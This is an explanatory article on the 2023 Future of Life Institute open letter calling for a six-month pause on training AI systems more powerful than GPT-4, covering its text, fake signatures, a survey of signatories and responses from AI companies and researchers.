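# How the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments was received

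## The letter: what it asked for and how it was published

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest large language model (a program that learns from a huge body of text to produce text) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, though most people first saw it about a week later. Tens of thousands signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and winner of the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Elon Musk; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No company paused. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, FLI's look back after a year, that the companies had if anything sped up.

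FLI is a US nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its main concern about AI is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a physicist at MIT. Musk, who signed the letter, gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described FLI as funded and advised by Musk.

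OpenAI had launched GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter and less than four months after ChatGPT. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was using its models in the Bing search engine, and Google had rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people were anxious about this pace but kept quiet because they feared looking like Luddites. He said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether to slow down. This account is convenient for him, since he gave it six months later, when no pause had happened, but it fits the letter, which is much more specific about why to stop than about how.

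### The text, in order

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. Once it ends, the developer can offer the model to millions of users without repeating the run. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. FLI wanted to halt only training runs that would produce a model more capable than the frontier model of the day, not the use of existing models.

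The letter opens by claiming that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence pose profound risks, and that the laboratories racing to build them are not planning for those risks carefully enough. A footnote cites twelve varied works in support of the first claim. They include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a study of GPT models and the labour market, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models whose authors soon objected to this use of it. For the further claim that current systems already compete with people at general tasks, FLI cited two reports on GPT-4, neither of them independent, since one was by OpenAI and the other by researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

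The letter then asks whether society should let machines fill its information channels with propaganda and falsehood; automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones; develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace humans; and risk losing control of civilization. The first question is about something a chatbot could help with in 2023 and the last is about existential risk, and the letter gives no argument leading from one to the other. FLI didn't answer the questions, but said "unelected tech leaders" should not be the ones to decide them.

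FLI argued that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that larger possible effects require stronger confidence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. FLI also cited OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast they increase the computation they use. FLI wrote that this point had arrived.

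The letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. FLI did not name the key actors or set a deadline for arranging the pause, and Fortune (2023) noted that the letter gave no way to verify one. Retellings tend to omit "at least", but six months was a minimum, and a signatory could read the letter as support for a much longer halt.

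During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. FLI wanted systems that followed the protocols to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard that matches the standard of proof in criminal trials. In a footnote it claimed ample legal precedent and cited the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker test. Cars pass it even though they kill people, but they would not be called safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The OECD principles are also recommendations, not law. The letter does not address whether anyone could write protocols that met FLI's standard, in six months or longer.

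Alongside the protocols, FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on AI governance. The letter has seven items, which FLI called a minimum:

1. new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power;
3. provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models;
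4. a robust system of auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
6. robust public funding for technical AI safety research;
7. well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption AI will cause, especially to democracy.

FLI sometimes counted six measures instead of seven, because its newsletter combined the third and fourth. None of the seven depends on a pause, and some of them stayed on government agendas longer than the pause did. FLI conceded within days that the measures would take more than six months. The pause was meant to build political will for them, and on 12 April FLI published a separate set of recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

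The request had explicit limits from the start, though much of the coverage left them out. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in the letter that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, it added that the pause would affect very few developers and would not cover systems already on the market, such as GPT-4, or all research. FLI also wanted developers to make existing models more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

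### Who wrote it, and what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and other AI experts, and with the heads of several nonprofits working on AI. The other signatories had no part in writing it and, by FLI's account, learned of it only when asked to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student survey of early signatories at MIT, found that FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication. People asked to sign could only accept the text as written or decline, so a signature is weak evidence that the person agreed with any particular line.

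The letter asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define the phrase. FLI supplied a definition in the FAQ, writing that most researchers agreed that the total computation in a training run was currently a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This total is usually called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the compute of a run before starting it, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

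FLI gave no number, however, and outsiders could not easily work one out. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the usual details about the model, as Akhil (2023) complained in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* on the same day that the FAQ appeared. A rival laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess where the line was unless OpenAI disclosed its figure or a government picked one.

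Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as training methods improve. Tegmark told Albergotti that the human brain does comparably difficult things on about 20 watts, and that developers were using far more hardware than necessary to compensate for "incredibly lousy software". If he is right, better methods will let ever smaller training runs match GPT-4, and a fixed limit on compute will become less effective each year. This hardly matters for a six-month pause, but it matters a good deal if "at least" six months is taken to mean an indefinite one.

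In the same interview, Tegmark came closest to saying how outsiders might check on a pause. He pointed out that few companies make the specialised chips and that the facilities housing them draw megawatts of power and are visible from space, so governments could begin by requiring chip makers to know who their big customers are. A government would then know where the computing power is, but not whether a given building was breaking the pause by training a new model or only answering questions with an old one.

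FLI also had to answer whether anyone had done such a thing before. The letter has a footnote with four technologies that society had paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline (genetic changes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. These are mostly cases of lasting prohibition or taboo, which is not what FLI was asking for. The FAQ has a better example, the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. On FLI's telling, scientists first halted their experiments because of possible hazards. Leading researchers and government experts then met, prohibited some experiments and designed rules under which the rest could go ahead, and great progress in biotechnology followed. (The Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI cites at the top of the letter,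 are something else: they date from 2017 and take their name from the same Californian meeting place.)

FLI wanted the same order of events as at Asilomar, with the halt first and the rules after. But in FLI's account of 1975, scientists stopped their own experiments, while the 2023 letter went to companies that, FLI wrote, might privately want a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. FLI thought a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop together when they see the danger themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that commercial rivals will.

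### The leak, the false names and the correction

FLI had planned to release the letter to everyone at once, with press coverage under embargo until then, but somebody shared it on social media early. Vice dates publication to Tuesday 28 March, while *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the date he signed. The letter itself is dated 22 March, the week before it became public.

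The signature list was already live when the link got out, and pranksters added false names to it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top. Altman's name was especially surprising because it implied that he was calling on his own company to stop. When Brandon Gorrell, of the media company Pirate Wires, asked about the two names, Anthony Aguirre replied for FLI that both were fake and that it had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name appeared again, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. Others impersonated the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. On 29 March Hendrix still found a "John Wick" on the list, whose occupation was given as massage therapist.

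FLI responded by continuing to collect signatures but not displaying new ones until its checks caught up. It posted a notice saying so, and added that it had verified the names near the top of the list directly with the signatories. Those were the names the press cared about, and a Reuters reporter separately confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, had signed. By 31 March FLI was vouching for everyone at the top of the list, but not for the thousands further down.

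A second mistake was in the text. The version that reporters first received asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". Wired quoted the line in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, and an OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, responded that the company was not training GPT-5. On the evening of 29 March, Wired changed its story to match the final letter, which omits those words, and explained that an earlier draft had contained an error. The deletion also meant that the letter no longer singled out one company's training run. FLI was now asking laboratories not to begin training such systems, and if Wong was right, OpenAI could comply for a while without changing its plans.

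### How many people signed

Published signature counts range from about a thousand to more than fifty thousand. On 29 March Hendrix and Fortune reported 1,000 to 1,100 names, and at the start of April Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, gave about 1,800. But FLI claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter of 31 March, and its FAQ of the same day mentioned more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, more people than the public list could have held. The counts differ because the public display was frozen, so reporters counted only the names they could see while FLI counted the signatures it had received.

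The figure "over 50,000" comes from Struckman and Kupiec, writing in June 2023, and also appears in *AI open letter debate*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. But FLI's own copy of the letter from 5 May has 27,565 signatures, fewer than the newsletter had claimed five weeks earlier, and the counter on FLI's website stood at 31,810 in August 2026. Most likely the 50,000 includes everyone who filled in the form, while the lower totals include only names that passed whatever vetting FLI managed to do. This is an inference, because the counter has no explanation of what it leaves out. Aguirre, writing for FLI on the letter's first anniversary, used "more than 30,000", so that is the safer number to quote.

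## The signatories: why people signed a request they did not expect to be met

Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but signing did not necessarily mean that they wanted training to stop. Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. Hardly any had expected a pause, and several disagreed with much of the text.

### The MIT survey

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a data science course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, because they expected mail from an MIT address to at least get through. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people and offered two questionnaires to those who had no time for a half-hour interview. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics,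 active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

The paper has had no peer review, and it describes its sample as exceptionally small and its bias as "unabashed". It covers only signatories who were willing to answer a student's email, so it has no evidence about people who read the letter and declined to sign. Nearly all the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May, when the letter had been public for about a month and no company had paused. Signatories who said then that they had never expected a pause may have been revising their March expectations in hindsight. The finding is still probably right, because supporters who spoke or wrote in the first days also had low expectations.

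Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone had signed expecting a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of the roughly two-page letter.

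Those cases are striking, but other people were happier with the text. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to take a step back and let everybody "breathe a bit". Another respondent struggled to think of any point in history when a six-month cool-down would not have improved the adoption of a technology. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so you weigh it up, and on average it matched what he believed. Struckman and Kupiec took his answer to be typical.

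### What the respondents wanted

Struckman and Kupiec sort the reasons for signing into four groups: to slow the field down, to give developers cover for being cautious, to get regulators to act, and to make the public pay attention. Several people had more than one reason.

Everyone they heard from thought AI was moving too fast. Rosman's reason was that engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, whereas with AI there might be only "one shot at getting something right". Others thought the companies were doing bad engineering. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, asked people to imagine a railway business that moved fast and broke things. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge does not build one and let the public try it.

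These complaints are about releasing products, whereas FLI's pause would have left existing products alone and stopped some of the research behind their successors. Barto and Phillip Isola had little in common with FLI's request beyond a wish to slow down. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry that did not inhibit research. Isola, who works on AI at MIT and once spent a year as a visitor at OpenAI, said he would be more comfortable if development happened only in a research setting, though he thought research and industry were hard to separate.

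Most respondents thought the companies were stuck in a competition, and the idea that the letter could give developers cover starts from that view. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world", but that a pause was unlikely partly because none of them trusted the others to pause too. A public letter might help a little, because managers at rival companies who want to delay a release can all point to it. Reiner thought this had already happened and that the companies had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. The evidence is against him, since even Aguirre, looking back for FLI, saw no slowdown. Perilli had not expected one, saying that people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence would hardly let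 a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

People who had given up on the companies looked to governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," Winfield said. But John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, thought governments generally did not understand technology except as a source of tax revenue. Isola was cautiously optimistic about the Biden administration, saying, "They'll probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it."

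Nearly everyone also wanted the public to notice. Joe Kwon, who researches how models behave in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with attention to risks and proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". James Koppel, a software researcher who worries mostly about existential risk, was willing to do a lot to get one more person to take AI risks seriously. Vardi signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders, some of them in industry, that AI is too important to leave to the free market. The letter does not contain that statement, and the closest line is the one about "unelected tech leaders".

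Only one of the four aims, slowing the field down, comes close to requiring an actual pause. The letter could alert legislators and newspaper readers even if no company obeyed it. Tegmark, FLI's president, had much the same purpose by his own account. His aims and the signatories' were closer to each other than to the letter's literal request.

Respondents mostly described dangers they could already see. Most brought up lost jobs. Barto was worried about propaganda, Vardi about a flood of better phishing emails, and Rosman about criminals who clone a voice from a short recording and fake a kidnapping. Reiner thought a handful of companies were close to being more powerful than the largest states. Winfield was angry that content moderators in poorer countries screen traumatic material for a tiny fraction of a Meta salary and with no psychological support. Critics would soon accuse FLI of passing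 over such harms in favour of speculative ones, and some of the signatories would have agreed.

### Signatories who gave their reasons in public

Bengio was the most eminent AI researcher on the list, and FLI had consulted him on the text, but he did not fully defend it. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023), he wrote that he had signed to alert the public, and that hope of the technology companies slowing down was "slim". He compared the effort with climate policy, where decades of failure are no reason to give up because every reduction in future damage helps. At the press conference on 29 March, as Mila reported, he had already said that six months would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere".

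Yoshua Bengio's reasons for signing were largely political. Machines could now converse well enough to pass as human, which was Alan Turing's proposed test for machine intelligence, and people could use this against democracy. More powerful tools would also concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries. He wrote that ChatGPT had greatly sharpened commercial competition, and he feared that companies would abandon the habits of transparency and open science they had built over a decade. He would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He denied that the letter claimed GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and thought harm was likelier to come from people who used such tools with bad intentions or without understanding the consequences. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily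 in what we do now. He argued that distant risks are more uncertain, so we have to weigh them by their probability and not neglect people who are suffering today.

Russell, whom FLI had also consulted, was more worried about the machines themselves. According to CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a notice from his research centre at Berkeley, his Guardian article of 2 April explained why hundreds of prominent researchers had signed and argued that governments must step in if the big companies refused to see the risks. Struckman and Kupiec quote an exchange from the article in which Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed its own internal goals and was pursuing them. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Two months later Russell told CNN (2023) that it was impossible to tell whether large language models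 were safe, because nobody understood how they worked or knew whether they reasoned.

Russell's argument supports the letter's request better than Bengio's does. If nobody can tell whether a model has goals of its own, making a more capable one is risky whatever its owners intend, and a halt to training is a sensible response. If the main danger is propaganda, GPT-4 was already capable enough to be a problem, and rules on how people use models, which Bengio also called for, would do more than a limit on the next training run.

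Within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected other people's reasons in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, backed the letter because of existential risk. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, did not agree with everything in it but thought it a good reality check. Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), signed because he thought it was a step in the right direction, though not nearly a big enough one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, also called it a step in the right direction but refused to sign because six months was too little. Soares said that he agreed more with Yudkowsky's position than with the letter. He and Yudkowsky had almost the same opinion of the text, yet only Soares signed it, as did Vardi, with whom he agreed about very little.

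Victoria Krakovna was a notable signatory because she was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and one of the few places that a pause could have affected. She was also one of FLI's founders, so her signature is weak evidence of dissent at DeepMind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had a different difficulty as a signatory, because he was well known for arguing that large language models are much less impressive than they look. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked such signatories two questions, which Mowshowitz reprinted. If GPT-4 is too stupid, shouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer? And if it is too smart, why not say so? One answer is that a system can be fluent enough that people believe it and unreliable enough that they shouldn't, and a more capable successor may gain fluency faster than reliability. Barto made nearly this point to Struckman and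 Kupiec when he said that readers trust a respectable journalist partly because the journalist will retract what turns out to be false, and that nobody knows how to make a chatbot do the same.

Company heads who signed had less to lose than it might seem. Emad Mostaque hedged his support in public, and his company, Stability AI, was best known for generating images and had nothing close to GPT-4, so a pause on more powerful systems would not have stopped its work. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, about three weeks before the letter appeared, and a halt at the frontier would give a newcomer time to catch up. Musk may still have been sincere, since he had given FLI millions in 2015 to work on the dangers of AI, but the potential benefit to his company makes his signature weak evidence of that.

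### Mowshowitz's defence: practising coordination early

Mowshowitz didn't expect the pause to happen either, though he would have been "thrilled" if it had. He thought almost all of its value would be in the precedent, and estimated that its direct effect would be tiny. Whoever was training a successor to GPT-4 would stop for six months, but would keep collecting data, improving methods, and building products on top of existing models. The idle hardware could be used for GPT-4. When training resumed, the new model would benefit from nearly six months of better methods, so the developer would lose very little. He used this argument to answer critics who thought a pause would wreck progress, and argued that those who thought it pointless were looking at the wrong effect.

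He wanted the pause to build trust. In his view, the biggest barrier to coordination is often that the parties don't trust each other, and a small pause that sacrificed little would show that rivals can stop together and make it easier for laboratories to do so again when the danger was real. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that those who want coordination later should start now, even if now is too early, because "When it isn't too early, it is already too late." He also thought training was the right stage at which to practise, because it is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment and a lot of expertise. By his count, at most four organisations could have trained something beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. Almost anyone can build on a finished model, so controlling that would be much harder.

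Mowshowitz drew a parallel with a test that OpenAI allowed before releasing GPT-4, in which the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) checked whether the model itself might be dangerous. He considered the test close to useless as protection because ARC examined a much less capable version than the final one, made only modest attempts to get it to act independently, and finished before OpenAI connected the model to outside tools, which happened less than two weeks after release. He still valued the test as practice for later ones that would matter.

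He had two serious complaints about the text. First, FLI had mixed worries about propaganda and jobs with the worry that AI might kill everyone. He was sure FLI had done this on purpose, since halting training is a natural first step against either, but he thought the two needed very different treatment. Second, he thought the burden of proof on developers was close to a ban, because no technology with large social effects could ever meet FLI's standard. If FLI wanted a full halt, he would have preferred it to say so. His own standard would have required certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and a public risk assessment before release.

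Most of the objections Mowshowitz answered were that the letter was too vague. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom he treated as the leader of the opposition, complained that it did not deal with the politics of regulation or say what would follow the pause. Mowshowitz replied that nobody refuses a ceasefire because the parties haven't written the trade agreement. When Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, Mowshowitz answered that six weeks would achieve nothing and nobody would agree to six years. He had more sympathy for the forecaster Matthew Barnett, who disliked signing something mainly for the signal it sends. But Mowshowitz thought an actual pause would have enough substance to justify signing.

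The defence is weakest in this last reply. Mowshowitz's argument about rehearsal applies only to a pause that takes place. Laboratories would learn to trust each other by stopping together, and they did not stop. A failed request may instead teach them that rivals will carry on and that ignoring a famous letter has no consequences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another critic whom Mowshowitz cites, feared that a premature alarm would make people less likely to heed a later one. Neither effect is easy to measure. But Mowshowitz thought a pause was unlikely, so his case for the letter must rest mostly on its effect on public debate, which is what Struckman and Kupiec's respondents had said they wanted from it.

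*Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed readers to the letter so that they could sign. Mati later added that it would probably have been harmful for some laboratories to pause on their own. Mati wanted humanity to get better at pausing together and at forecasting risk. On that view, one company stopping alone would have been bad practice, because the others would have learned only that companies that hold back fall behind.

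Mowshowitz was still making a version of his argument in 2026. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he praised a new letter by laboratory employees for separating the groundwork for a future intervention from a call to intervene now. In 2023 FLI had asked for both, so anyone who wanted only the groundwork also had to sign for the pause.

### What a signature is evidence of

If Vardi signed the letter while rejecting nearly every line, his signature is evidence that he thought it better for the letter to get attention than not, but not that he agreed with any particular sentence. All of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents would accept that AI was moving too fast and that the free market alone could not be trusted with it, but they agreed on little else. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Rosman wanted limits on public access to the largest models. Vardi and Isola raised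 the possibility of treating advanced AI as governments treat nuclear and biological weapons, and Koppel thought that nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity.

The signatures are also not independent. Baeza-Yates thought the request was wrong but signed partly because it was likely to have an impact "given the main signatories". If others reasoned as he did, some people signed because of who else had signed, and a thousand names are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgments. FLI has not published a count of the people who declined. The letter is good evidence that many experts were worried enough to say so in public, which a lot of people did not know in March 2023, but it can't show what share of experts were worried, or about what.

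The Future of Life Institute was fairly careful not to speak for the signatories, and its FAQ carries a disclaimer that the answers do not necessarily reflect their views. Newspaper readers, however, mostly saw the names beside the most alarming lines. Vardi, for example, said "Doomsday is not upon us", but he lent his reputation to a text that asks whether we should risk losing control of civilization. He got the attention he wanted, and people misunderstood him as a result.

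The companies could conclude that the demand for a pause was weak. Struckman and Kupiec's paper, public by June 2023, suggested that many signatories would not keep pressing for one, but would press for regulation, openness or safer products instead. A laboratory that ignored the pause and talked to legislators about rules was giving a fair number of them roughly what they wanted.

A shorter text makes a signature easier to interpret. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the aim was to establish a consensus about the risks. Nobody could sign that sentence while disagreeing with most of it. But it contained no request to stop anything, so the heads of the leading laboratories also signed it.

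## The companies and their researchers: the objection that a pause could not work

FLI addressed the letter to all AI laboratories, but only a handful could have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4. The heads of the leading ones, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, did not sign. The companies' public responses were milder than this suggests. They hardly disputed that AI could be dangerous, and some were friendly to the letter, but they doubted that a pause could work. Several people with no company to defend shared that doubt.

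### What the companies answered

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, neither endorsed nor rejected the pause. A spokesperson said it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to AI safety, and pointed to an older post on the company's blog (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Microsoft declined to comment (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

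Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the podcast Hard Fork on 31 March that it was not fully clear to him how anyone would carry out a pause. Asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to do it without governments. He liked the spirit of the letter, which he took to be a conversation starter, and he wanted regulation, so long as governments did it well.

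Both of Pichai's points are already in the letter. FLI asked for a joint pause because it believed no company could risk stopping alone, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one. His answer mostly confirms FLI's account of the problem. In the remarks that Mollman reported, Pichai did not address the harder question of whether Google would stop if OpenAI did.

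Altman responded on 13 April, by video link to an event at MIT. "The letter is missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed with moving cautiously and being more rigorous about safety but, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*, did not think the letter was the best way to do it. He also objected to an early draft's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5, saying it was not and would not be for some time.

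Altman's complaint about nuance is fair, since FLI had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4". But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so Altman could have supplied some of the missing detail. Less than seven weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which is hardly more nuanced, as Fortune (2023) remarked.

Altman had a stronger point when he said that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues and that the letter left out. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plugins, which connect the model to the internet and to other software. FLI had deliberately exempted products already on the market. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, worried more about what people would build around a model than about the next training run. AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus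 to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported that Altman also said at the MIT event that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. If so, a limit on the size of training runs would miss much of the progress that worried people. That is a reason for a broader pause, but Altman did not offer to pause the plugins.

OpenAI may have come close to doing what FLI asked. On 16 May Altman told the US Senate that the company had no plans to train the model that would become GPT-5 within the next six months, and in June he said in India that it was "nowhere close". Together, his statements mean that OpenAI expected to do no GPT-5 training for almost eight months after the date on the letter, longer than FLI's six-month minimum. OpenAI could drop this plan at any time, and the plan bound no other company and produced no shared safety protocols.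 But it suggests that a six-month pause would have required little change to OpenAI's plans. If Altman had made the plan a public promise, Pichai would have known what at least one of the "others" was doing.

Outsiders could not check the plan either. The Decoder noted that Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded in February, from Nvidia's graphics card sales, that GPT-5 was already in training. Altman contradicted them, but the public had only his statement as evidence.

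Hassabis gave his reasons much later, to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. Fortune (2026) covered a London event where the two appeared together when the biography, *The Infinity Machine*, was new. Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month moratorium would not help, because the whole world would have to stop, including China, and he asked who would monitor it. He thought a pause could even make things worse. If everyone stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a gifted programmer in their parents' garage would end up with the power of a data centre, and the race would be far wilder than before. Safety researchers took up this argument, known as the overhang objection, in September 2023. As things stood, Hassabis said, there was perhaps some hope, because the few leading actors all knew each other.

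His example takes ten years, and nothing much like it could happen in six months. His remark about the few leading actors supports FLI's side. If coordination is easiest while a handful of people who know each other control the frontier, then 2023 was a good time to try it, as Mowshowitz had said about practising early. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said that racing made it harder to keep AI safe, but that rules work only when most nations agree to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do".

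### Researchers who worried and did not sign

Company heads have an obvious interest in believing that a pause is impossible. Scott Aaronson and Geoffrey Hinton had less to gain from that belief, and they took the dangers seriously.

Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety, but in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* he spoke only for himself. He wrote that opinion inside OpenAI was more diverse than outsiders might think, and that some people there had forcefully argued for slowing down. He could imagine joining them, and said one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him. He wanted the signatories to give a coherent reason for stopping at that point and for six months.

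Mowshowitz answered the questions about the length of the pause and whether GPT-4 was too clever or too stupid. Aaronson also asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet, since terrible people were bound to misuse them too, and how anyone would know when it was safe to start again. He thought that people who expect AI to become to humans what humans are to orangutans could answer both questions. They could say that AI is unlike any earlier technology, and that it is safe to resume once we understand the systems well enough to explain why they will do no harm. He saw no such answer for signatories who feared only propaganda and lost jobs, unless they would also say that governments should have paused the printing press to avert Europe's religious wars.

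He doesn't consider a middle position. Governments make companies test new drugs and aircraft before the public can use them, and people can support that without believing in a risk of extinction. But this precedent justifies testing before release more easily than a halt to training, so it only partly helps the signatories.

A colleague in academic AI who doubts the extinction scenarios offered Aaronson an explanation for the six-month length. Researchers had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, only for GPT-4 to make them obsolete within months, and they didn't want the same to happen to their new papers on GPT-4. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilization but was just enough to get papers into conferences. Mowshowitz thought this too cynical. The reason is better than either of them allowed, because outsiders can't finish assessing a system if its maker replaces it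 first. Alexis Hunt, who commented under the post, would have chosen eighteen months, as long enough for a government to write rules and short enough to force it to do so.

Hinton did as much as anyone to develop neural networks, the technique behind GPT-4, and shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He was still at Google when the letter came out, and left at the start of May to speak openly about his fears. Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* that he had not signed because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". According to Fortune (2023), he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", though he considered the risk existential and close. He wanted development to continue because the possible benefits were so great, but with comparable effort devoted to the dangers. MIT Sloan reported that he thought stopping might be rational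 but was naive to expect, given the competition between companies and between countries.

Hinton did not think a pause would be a mistake, but he predicted that it would not happen. Bengio predicted the same and signed the letter anyway. They differed on whether it was worth asking for something they did not expect to get. Hinton's position is partly circular, because a pause becomes less realistic each time an eminent person who thinks it might be rational declines to ask for it. He admitted that he had no solution.

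### The case for carrying on

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun both opposed the pause. Ng, who had helped start Google's deep-learning research, ran Landing AI and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Ng had already called the proposal "a terrible idea" on Twitter, and on 7 April they held an online discussion titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). VentureBeat reported that thousands watched.

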